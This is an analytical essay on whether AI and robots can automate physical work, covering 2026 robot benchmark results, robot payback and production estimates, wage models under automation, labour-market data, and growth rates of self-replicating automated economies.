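Binder's figure of 20 applies when tasks cannot replace one another at all and everyone moves to the last task. The first condition is cautious, since any elasticity of substitution above zero gives a higher ceiling, but the second is very optimistic. An accountant or a lorry driver would have to do the last task as well as the people who already do it, wherever the work is. The figure also depends on the last task taking up 5 percent of working hours today. If it took 20 percent, moving everyone there would multiply its workforce by only five.

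How realistic this is depends on what the last tasks are. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Many people could learn to help with the care fairly soon, but electricians need years of training. Having AI direct workers could shorten that training considerably. If it let even one in ten of the freed workers do useful electrical work, output could nearly triple before the shortage of electricians stopped its growth, even with no substitution between tasks.

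More workers would not help where the limit is something other than labour, such as the time concrete takes to harden or the number of forges that can make turbine rotors. They also would not help with a task that only a few particular people can do, such as approving a power line.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations already account for Binder's point, since workers in them move freely to whatever tasks remain. Growth is slow because machines take over the other tasks at only 1.7 percent a year. Binder's calculation, by contrast, starts after machines have taken over 19 of the 20 tasks. Many of those 19 are physical, so how long it takes to automate them all depends largely on robots.

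## Whether robots can take over physical work

A robot needs a body that can do the job and software that can control it. If robots are limited mainly by poor control, better AI would help quickly, because owners could install it on machines they already have. It would help less if the main problem is weak hands, missing sensors, short battery life, breakdowns or too little training data, because engineers would also have to build better robots or collect the data.

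### What remote-controlled machines show

Binder argues that robots are limited by their control rather than their hardware. Industrial arms have had more force and precision than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. When people supply the control, machines can do skilled work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Even crude hands can be enough. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder also expects firms to redesign the work, for example by mounting tools directly on a robot's arm so it needs no fingers to hold them.

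This record shows that machines can do such work, but not that they can do it cheaply. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Part of the extra cost was the operator's wage, which AI would remove. But if the machines themselves were slow or clumsy, better control would not fix that.

A direct test would compare how well a task is done by a person working by hand, a person operating a robot remotely, and an AI operating the same robot. The gap between the AI and the remote operator would measure how far the AI's control of the robot falls short of a person's. The limits of the robot would explain most of the gap between remote operation and working by hand.

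### How robot models learn

Many leading robot models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google built the first one, RT-2, by taking a language model that could already interpret images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 learned to produce the numbers that set the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second.

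Many demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records what happens. Each hour of this data requires a person and a robot for an hour. Simulation is much faster. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, trained one layer of its Helix 02 model in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. The company varied the conditions so that the skills would carry over to real robots.

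Another method is to record people at work without any robot. Figure's collection of these recordings, Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, which is equivalent to 2,100 people recording without a break. The method resembles Forethought's idea of putting cameras on manual workers.

Since September 2026, general-purpose models have also controlled robots directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can use camera images to specify where a gripper should move next, although OpenAI did not build it for robots. In November, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general research and product groups. The company said its general models' success with robots had prompted the change (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). It was also under pressure to cut costs.

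### Success rates in 2026

Experiments that vary the software on the same robot give partial evidence on what limits robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on one type of two-armed robot. Each model attempted six tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best average score, with credit for partly finished tasks, was 48 percent.

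Five of the models stacked bowls in at least 70 percent of attempts, and the other four in at most 25 percent. The bowls had such thin walls that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The better models checked their grip by trying to lift the bowl, so good control made up for the missing sense of touch. But in 180 attempts at standing bottles upright, the models stood one bottle upright six times and never two. The bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost to their limit. One slow model also left the arms extended so long while it computed its next move that they occasionally overheated.

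The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2 percent two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Doubling the success rate without new hardware is strong evidence that control was a major limit. It does not show how much further better control could raise the success rate before hardware becomes the limit.

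Training data makes a similar difference. Figure sent humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes they had never entered, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 56 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for a version that had not learned from the Index recordings, as Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Scoring was strict, with any toy left out or any safety intervention by a person counting as a failure. But the robots had already learned these three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new kinds of work. They were also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

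Precise work remains difficult for robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. It ranked first of 43 models with a success rate of 22 percent, but its rate on precision tasks was only 4 percent. They stopped their tests on real robot arms after 33 attempts because the model's unsafe commands had damaged the hardware. By December, a specialised model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led the simulated ranking with 36 percent, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). General models also struggle with walking and finger control. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports five attempts to walk a simple obstacle course, all of which failed before the end.

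Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks on real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground, which ranks robot models, calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the success rate will reach nine in ten within a year, with each success taking three minutes and costing $12. At the average pace of the past two years, the rate would reach about one in four. The faster forecast is based on less than three months of data, but it includes precision tasks, where the leading model's results have improved sharply after a year without measurable progress.

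### From success rates to hours between failures

A factory manager needs to know how often the line will stop. On one BMW production line, a worker or robot has to load a part every 37 seconds, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). The average time between failures is then

37 seconds / (1 − success rate).

| Success rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 56% | 84 seconds |
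| 99% | about 1 hour |
| 99.9% | about 10 hours |

In one test, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to decide on a single movement, so it could make only two decisions before the next part was due.

Robots in commercial use are far more reliable, but they do simpler work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI, puts the reliability of warehouse robots that pick up varied items at over 99 percent, and possibly 99.9 percent. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which stays in one place in an area closed to people, works at close to human speed and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. The survey found robots three to ten times slower than people at most other tasks. No robot could assemble flat-pack furniture, and in the closest attempt a person put in all the screws.

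Robots are therefore profitable mainly where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Rivière and Denain consider low speed a smaller obstacle than poor transfer, which is the difficulty of applying a skill to new objects and places. A slow robot can make up time by working 20 hours a day, but one that needs retraining for every new part saves little labour. Helix 2.5, which came out seven months after their survey, suggests that more training data can improve transfer considerably.

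### Who uses humanoid robots

Most humanoids do not yet do factory work. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that makers shipped just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, of which about 4,000 went to manufacturing (13 percent) or to warehouses and logistics (5 percent). Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that these uses and carmaking would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. 第一财经's *2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from amusement parks, shops and other public places.

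The factory trials have exposed weaknesses in the machines as well as the software. Figure's robots helped build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Problems with the electronics in their forearms and wrists led Figure to redesign them, and 40 of the newer robots now work at the plant. These faults support the view that hardware matters, though better AI could help engineers find and fix them.

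Investors are paying for expected progress more than for present work. In October, Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion despite having no revenue (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026).

### Building sites and driverless cars

Building sites lack the stable conditions that make warehouse robots useful. Rivière and Denain found that construction robots mostly do single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. A bricklaying robot can save labour, but people still have to prepare the site, bring the materials and do the other trades' work. A general-purpose construction robot would have to work on a site that changes every day.

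Driverless cars show what can happen when such changes are applied to a mature robot. People have driven cars skilfully for over a century, so the main obstacle to automating them was perception and control. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now gives more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

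On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars continued to run on city streets.

The safety record is strong evidence that AI can outperform people at a demanding physical task. The ban shows that good average performance may not satisfy regulators if the robot handles unusual situations badly. Blocked routes and people redirecting traffic are common on building sites. A robot that moves slowly and stops when unsure would be less dangerous there than a car on a freeway, but frequent stops would reduce the labour it saves.

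### When a robot pays for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could repay its cost in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour that costs $30 an hour. The saving is 24 × $30, or $720 a day, and $30,000 / $720 is 42 days. More generally,

payback time in days = price / (24 × hourly labour cost × speed × uptime − daily running cost).

A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 60 percent of the day (its uptime) does as much in a day as a person does in 3.6 hours. It saves $108 a day and pays for itself in about nine months.

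The table adds an illustrative maintenance cost of 20 percent of the robot's price per year.

| Price | Labour cost per hour | Speed and uptime | Maintenance | Net saving per day | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30 | human speed, no downtime | none | $720 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | $30 | quarter speed, 60% | none | $108 | 9 months |
| $30,000 | $30 | quarter speed, 60% | 20% a year | $92 | 11 months |
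| $30,000 | $10 | quarter speed, 60% | 20% a year | $20 | 4 years |
| $200,000 | $30 | quarter speed, 60% | 20% a year | −$2 | never |

If displaced workers accepted lower wages, firms would have less reason to buy robots, because the robots would take longer to pay for themselves. The price of the robots matters just as much. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder expects full-sized ones to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of roughly $200,000 today, falling to $50,000 by 2050. At $200,000, a robot would have to be considerably faster or more reliable than the one in the last row to be worth buying.

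These calculations leave out the cost of running the AI. The cheapest model that Leet and colleagues tested cost 38 cents per completed step, such as putting one object in a safe. A worker on $30 an hour who takes five seconds to do the same step costs four cents. But the lowest cost in the tests had fallen by a factor of 6.2 in 55 days, and another such fall would bring it to six cents, so computing costs are unlikely to keep robots uneconomic for long. Speed, breakdowns and the price of the machine will probably matter more.

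### How many humanoids factories could make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, examines the robot supply chain to estimate how quickly factories could produce capable robots. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Factories made 570,000 robotic arms, but that number was doubling only every eight years.

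The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire output, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand production, since making reducers does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

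Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual tasks. They consider the following annual rates of production possible by the end of 2030:

| Humanoids per year | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if the supply of reducers grows fast |
| over 15 million | only if things go unusually well |

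Output since then is hard to measure. *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 19,100 for the first half of 2026, but an industry official told 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, that China alone shipped more than 40,000. Counterpoint's figure for the same period falls between the two. For the third quarter, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped, according to *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). That is a rate of 64,000 a year, four times the total for 2025.

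Between the first half of the year and the third quarter, the rate of shipments grew fast enough to double in about eight months. If that growth continued, the rate would reach roughly 250,000 a year by the end of 2027, slightly above the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assume for that date. Production is on course for their scenario, but the surge in demand from useful work has not begun. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts only about 510,000 shipments in 2030, a third of the lowest rate in the table.

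At a quarter of human speed and 60 percent uptime, a robot does about 25 hours of human work a week. Ten million of them would replace a little over six million full-time workers, but billions of people do physical work. Faster and more reliable robots would replace more workers without any new factories. The supply-chain study also assumes that people build and run the factories, so it leaves out the growth that would come from robots making more robots.

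## Whether human workers stay needed, and at what wage

Even if factories made ten million robots a year, people would still do most physical work for some time. Employers would need them, but would not necessarily pay them well. An employer needs a person when there is no cheaper way to get a task done, while the wage depends on how much one more worker adds to output. That amount falls when more people share the same tools and sites. In Penn Today, Marinescu compares this to adding drivers without adding cars. Conversely, people whom machines could replace may still earn a wage if the machines are more useful elsewhere.

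### Crowding into physical jobs

In Kording and Marinescu's model, people and AI produce intelligence work, while people and physical capital produce physical work. A CES function, the type of formula used earlier for digital and physical work, combines the two into total output with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. AI substitutes easily for people in intelligence work (an elasticity of 2.2), but machines substitute poorly for them in physical work (0.6).

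Firms automate intelligence tasks first because the price of AI halves about every six months, much faster than the price of machines. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved about every 13 years.

Workers displaced from intellectual jobs move into physical ones until both kinds of work pay the same. Cheap AI raises pay by making physical workers more productive. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu give the example of a restaurant whose staff get more done because AI handles the marketing and food purchases. But more workers also have to share the existing kitchens, vehicles and machines, which lowers pay.

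With the model's main settings and a fixed stock of physical capital, the wage is proportional to

(Y / b)^(1/0.6),

where Y is total output and b is the share of workers in physical jobs. Wages therefore rise only if output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce does. Kording and Marinescu estimate that about 30 percent of Americans do physical work, based on how many need to use their feet or legs in their jobs. If a tenth of the other 70 percent joined them, the physical workforce would grow by 23 percent, and output would have to grow by 23 percent to keep wages level. If output did not grow at all, wages would fall by about 30 percent.

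### Why wages rise and then fall

In the baseline simulation, the stocks of AI and physical capital stay fixed while AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. The model's equations then give approximately this path:

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output, relative to no automation | Wage, relative to no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
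| 14% | 48% | 3.1 | 1.31 |
| 37% | 64% | 4.2 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 |

Output jumps at first because plentiful AI takes over tasks that relatively few people used to do. Later, intelligence is abundant and physical production limits output, so automating another task adds little. Workers keep moving into physical jobs, and wages fall. At full automation, wages are about a fifth below their peak but slightly higher than with no automation.

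Kording and Marinescu suggest that the economy had automated about 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. They get this figure from the share of cognitive jobs that are routine, which fell from 49 percent in 1976–89 to 35 percent in 2018, and they attribute the whole 14-point drop to information technology. But the share could also have fallen because other cognitive jobs grew, and the data end before AI chatbots spread.

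In the baseline simulation, wages begin to fall at 37 percent automation, according to a Business Insider interview with Marinescu quoted in Briefly's *AI pay gains could peak soon*. The exact threshold matters little, because wages barely change between 25 and 40 percent. Judging by the table, an economy at 14 percent has already had almost all of its wage gains.

But neither figure is a sound basis for a forecast. At 14 percent automation, 48 percent of workers in the model have physical jobs, far above the measured 30 percent. Kording and Marinescu also chose the weight of physical work in total output and the weight of capital in physical work to illustrate a rise and fall in wages.

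Several changes remove the fall:

- If the weight of physical work in output is 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout.
- If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. They also avoid a fall if it doubles every two years.
- If physical capital doubles during the transition, the equations put the final wage 44 percent above its starting level, higher than the peak in the table.

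The baseline holds the stock of AI fixed, which fits poorly with the model's premise that AI is rapidly getting cheaper. But growth in AI does not always protect wages. If virtual services can easily replace physical ones (an elasticity of substitution of 1.33) and the stock of AI doubles every two years, wages still fall before full automation and recover afterwards.

American capital input has grown by 3.4 percent a year since 1987, a rate that doubles it in about 20 years. If automation took that long, ordinary investment might prevent the fall in wages, but only if the new machines needed people to operate them. A reader commenting on Kording's blog post objects that if robots mainly lack intelligence, better AI would soon improve them too and remove the advantage of physical work. The evidence on robot control in the previous section partly supports this objection.

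### Wages when machines can do every job

Kording and Marinescu write that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour, but they consider this unlikely. *AGI Scenarios*, by Korinek and Suh, also predicts that wages would collapse under full automation. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all valuable work given enough computing power.

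Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if the task expands too or becomes ever more valuable. Producing energy and sheltering people are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Hospitality and the arts may be examples.

If only people did a bottleneck task while computing power kept growing, the price of that task would rise until automating it paid. All bottlenecks are therefore automated eventually, though people may keep some supplementary work. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that employing them saves:

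wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

An employer would not pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The wage does not fall to zero, because the computing power the machine would need has other uses and so still has a price.

Restrepo assumes that machines can do physical work and counts their energy use together with computing power, but the cost of the robots would also matter. The $30,000 robot in the earlier payback table that works at a quarter of human speed for 60 percent of the day does about 1,300 hours of human work a year. If it lasts five years, it costs $12,000 a year including maintenance, or roughly $9 per hour of human work before computing costs. Once such robots were plentiful, people could not earn much more than that for the same work. If the robots matched human speed and never stopped, the limit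 would be about $1.40 an hour.

Robot-made goods would also get cheaper, so a lower wage in dollars might buy as much as before. Restrepo argues that in a competitive market, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always form a separate economy without AGI and produce what they used to.

This argument requires that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Most physical workers also need land, energy and equipment, and an automated economy might outbid them for these. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AGI to increase the supply of these inputs. Even if the argument holds, it covers only total pay, so many individual workers could still lose out.

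Labour's share of income shrinks because computing power, unlike the number of workers, can grow without limit. If people's work is worth 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, labour earns half of all income. When computers supply 9,900 units, labour earns 1 percent, even if no one's wage has fallen.

That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By these figures, today's computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, although AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

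In today's economy, too, pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would reduce that share but raise average wages, though pay could fall in some sectors.

### Physical tasks that machines never learn

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model with physical tasks that are far more expensive to automate than cognitive ones. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which come easily to people, are harder for computers than mathematics or logic. If some essential physical tasks are impossible to automate, as Bara assumes, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computing power grows.

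This result follows from Bara's assumption that only people can do some essential task, which guarantees that people stay needed. Bara also uses a production formula with an elasticity of 1, which fixes the share of income that goes to physical work. If automating the tasks is very expensive but possible, labour's share eventually falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. Bara cites limits on energy and reaction time in robotics, but these are engineering problems rather than physical limits, since human bodies do the same tasks on the energy in their food.

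In Bara's numerical example, AI can automate cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But the example treats the world's computing capacity per second as if it were the capacity for a whole year. Correcting this cuts the 92 years to about six. The example also covers only about half a million full-time workers. For three billion workers, the corrected wait for physical work would be nearly 50 years. All these figures assume that computing capacity grows by only 22 percent a year and leave out the time needed to build robots.

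### What the job market shows

If office workers were already crowding into manual trades, employment in those trades should be rising and their pay should be falling behind. Neither is happening in American construction. AGC of America's *Construction firms add 28,000 jobs in November* (2025) reports that construction employment grew by 0.7 percent in the year to November 2025, against 0.6 percent for all nonfarm jobs. Later figures make even that growth doubtful, since Industrial Supply Magazine's *Employment rate holds steady at 4.3%* (2026) describes construction employment as essentially flat in 2025.

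Pay in construction has risen slightly faster than the private-sector average. Hourly earnings were 18.8 percent above that average in December 2024 and 19.9 percent above a year later, according to AGC of America's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment, 2022-2025* (2026). Specialty trade contractors, who include electricians and plumbers, paid 5.1 percent more in November 2025 than a year earlier. Relative pay rose while employment stayed flat, which suggests a shortage of skilled workers, such as the electricians that data centres need, more than an influx of newcomers. But unemployment was 5 percent in construction in December 2025, against 4.1 percent in the whole economy, so any shortage did not extend to every building worker.

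Not all physical work is doing well. Manufacturing employment fell in November 2025 for the seventh month in a row, according to Plant Services' *Latest BLS jobs report* (2025). In February 2026 manufacturing lost another 12,000 jobs, while the information industry, which includes software and publishing, lost 11,000, according to Trading Economics.

Office work has not collapsed either. Professional and business services, which include law and accounting firms, added jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Health care, transport and warehousing also grew. But Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites research by Slok showing that the wages offered for AI-exposed work are drifting lower.

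In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation cannot lower wages unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. They cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues in which demand for workers fell in jobs exposed to AI but rose overall. The share of workers in some physical jobs, such as food preparation, fell because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly, so workers were not crowding into those jobs.

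Industry employment totals are weak evidence of whether displaced office workers are entering the trades, because a construction firm also employs accountants and a software firm also employs cleaners. Records that follow people from job to job, together with vacancies by occupation, would be much clearer evidence.

### Is it good advice to learn a trade?

People who recommend learning a trade expect manual skills to stay scarce for longer than office skills. They are probably right, but the advantage has to last long enough to repay the training. An electrician who starts a four-year apprenticeship in early 2027 will qualify in 2031. At the historical pace of automation, machines would need about 41 years to take over half of the remaining human tasks, or 16 years at the pace of computer manufacturing. If Bayesian Investor is right, robots will match a typical person at general labour around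 2030, before the apprentice qualifies.

Even then, electricians' pay might not fall at once. Wiring an old building is harder than general labour, and robots would be scarce at first. Their owners could charge nearly as much as a human worker until factories had built enough robots. In Restrepo's model, pay adjusts gradually when machine capacity is the limit, but falls suddenly when know-how is the limit and capacity is plentiful. If millions of capable robots were already in use and lacked only the right software, an update could very quickly eliminate the extra pay a trade earns because its workers are scarce.

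Suppose an office worker gives up $20,000 a year during a four-year apprenticeship and afterwards earns $10,000 a year more than the office job would have paid. Recovering the lost $80,000 takes eight years, so the worker breaks even 12 years after starting. That is a reasonable investment if robots improve slowly and a poor one if they take over the trade by the mid-2030s. But if AI cut the office salary by $20,000, the apprenticeship would involve no loss of pay. The choice therefore depends as much on the future of the office job as on the progress of robots.

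Kording and Marinescu's model leaves out retraining costs, although they note that laid-off workers can face significant wage losses while they find new jobs and adapt their skills. People who need money immediately are likely to take jobs that require little training, such as delivery or warehouse work, so pay would probably fall there first as more workers compete for those jobs. Qualified electricians are protected from this competition because long apprenticeships and licences keep displaced workers out. Having AI direct workers on the job could shorten the training, which would help newcomers but expose electricians to more competition.

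Repetitive work in a factory or on a large new housing estate is more exposed to replacement by robots than repair work in old buildings, where every job is different.

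## How fast automated factories could reproduce themselves

Robots that wire buildings or assemble cars change who does the work. If robots can also build factories and more robots, they change how fast the economy can grow. Economists often describe production with the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the state of technology and α is the weight of capital. With α at 0.35, roughly capital's share of income in American business, a country that doubles its machines but not its workforce produces only 27 percent more (2^0.35 = 1.27). The next doubling takes twice as many new machines and again adds only 27 percent. People therefore have little reason to keep adding machines. According to Binder, today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces capital that has worn out.

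If factories can make workers as well as machines, then workers, machines and output can all double together. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, which is sceptical of such forecasts, this amounts to setting α at 1. The formula then becomes Y = A × K. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of all capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s × A − d, however many machines already exist. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the models, found that growth typically speeds up once AI lets capital "self-replicate", while labour's share of income falls.

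### An economy of machines and steel

The maximum self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1930s how to calculate it.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, including the robots that do all the work. Each new machine contains 0.4 units of steel. Producing one machine a year takes 1 machine in a machine factory, and producing one unit of steel a year takes 2 machines in a steel mill. The economy therefore needs 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 machines to produce one new machine a year, so each installed machine adds 1/1.8 = 0.56 machines a year. If 5 percent of machines wear out annually, the growth rate is 0.51, and the economy doubles in 0.69/0.51 = 1.4 years.

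| Change to the example | Machines needed to make one machine a year | Growth rate after wear | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Steel needs twice as much capital | 2.6 | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Machine factories need half as much capital | 1.3 | 0.72 | 1 year |
| All plants produce twice as much with the same machines | 0.9 | 1.06 | 8 months |

Doubling the capital that steelmaking needs cuts growth by a third rather than half, because the machine factories are as productive as before. For the same reason, improving only the machine factories speeds up growth less than proportionally.

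The economy grows fastest when 56 of every 100 machines are in machine factories and 44 are in steel mills. If only 20 were in steel mills, they would produce 10 units of steel a year, enough for 25 new machines, and most of the machine factories would stand idle.

For an economy with hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping takes the form

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x.

Here x lists the output of every industry. A is now a table of the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the 0.4 units of steel. B is a table of the capital each industry needs, D covers the replacement of worn-out capital, and g is the growth rate. The Von Neumann rate is the value of g at which all industries can grow together without any running short. *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (Vienneau, 2014) notes that it is also the highest possible rate of profit when wages are zero and robots make robots.

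### What American industry could do

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculated this rate for a real economy using official American input-output tables from 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much steel, electricity and plastic goes into a dollar's worth of machinery.

The calculation also requires data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Government statistics sort these into about 60 types, such as trucks or metalworking machinery, and Binder matched each type to the industry that makes it. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 percent. Binder then added the roads, water systems and public power stations that businesses rely on, which raised total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

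Next, Binder set consumption and foreign trade to zero and solved for the growth rate. Since most plants are idle at night, he did this for four levels of plant use, taken mainly from a Census Bureau survey of factories. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How plants operate | Free labour | With robot and computing costs | With those costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
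| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1 year) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the year, without stops | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (1 year) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people do, but equipment would still need time to cool and parts would still wear out. All these rates leave out construction delays, household consumption and the rising cost of raw materials, each of which would lower them.

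Replacing workers reduces growth only slightly because the replacements are cheap compared with the factories they work in. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs around the clock. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 people.

Both figures are optimistic by today's standards. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 60 percent of the day does less than a sixth of the work that Binder assumes. Firms would need six or seven times as many such robots, which is still within the tenfold test. But if each also cost $200,000, robot labour would be more than 40 times as expensive as in the central case, which the test does not cover.

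The computing figure is even less certain because it relies on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In reply to a reader, Binder agreed that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expected them to fall quickly.

### Industries that make machines

An economy growing at this rate would look very different from today's. The table shows each industry's share of output, with robot and computing costs included.

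| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal goods | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | none listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | none listed | 0.5% |

The first six industries produce about a tenth of output today and would come to produce more than three fifths. Binder advises against taking the exact shares literally, because prices would change a great deal along the way.

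Construction comes first in the table, but its poor record on output per worker matters little in this calculation. A building site that uses a lot of labour needs more robots, which are assumed to be cheap.

Other countries give results similar to America's. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using simpler tables of 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data gave implausible results, the growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. Binder could not find reliable figures for China, the world's largest manufacturer, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

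### Why methods from 1947 could be faster

The calculation so far assumes that robots work in factories designed for people on American wages. Binder later asked how fast the economy could grow if firms redesigned production for cheap robot labour, still without new technology. This version includes construction and transport delays, but assumes that AI shortens them to the fastest times industry has already achieved. With 2017 methods and plants running round the clock, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.68 a year.

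The most certain improvement is to stop providing things that only human workers need. An automated mining company needs no offices, payroll department, staff lunches or driver's cabs in its vehicles. Leaving these out raises the rate to 0.88.

Firms could also build machines more cheaply and accept that they wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. What the machine made in its later decades would add almost nothing to the total, so the extra steel needed to make it last that long would be better used in another machine.

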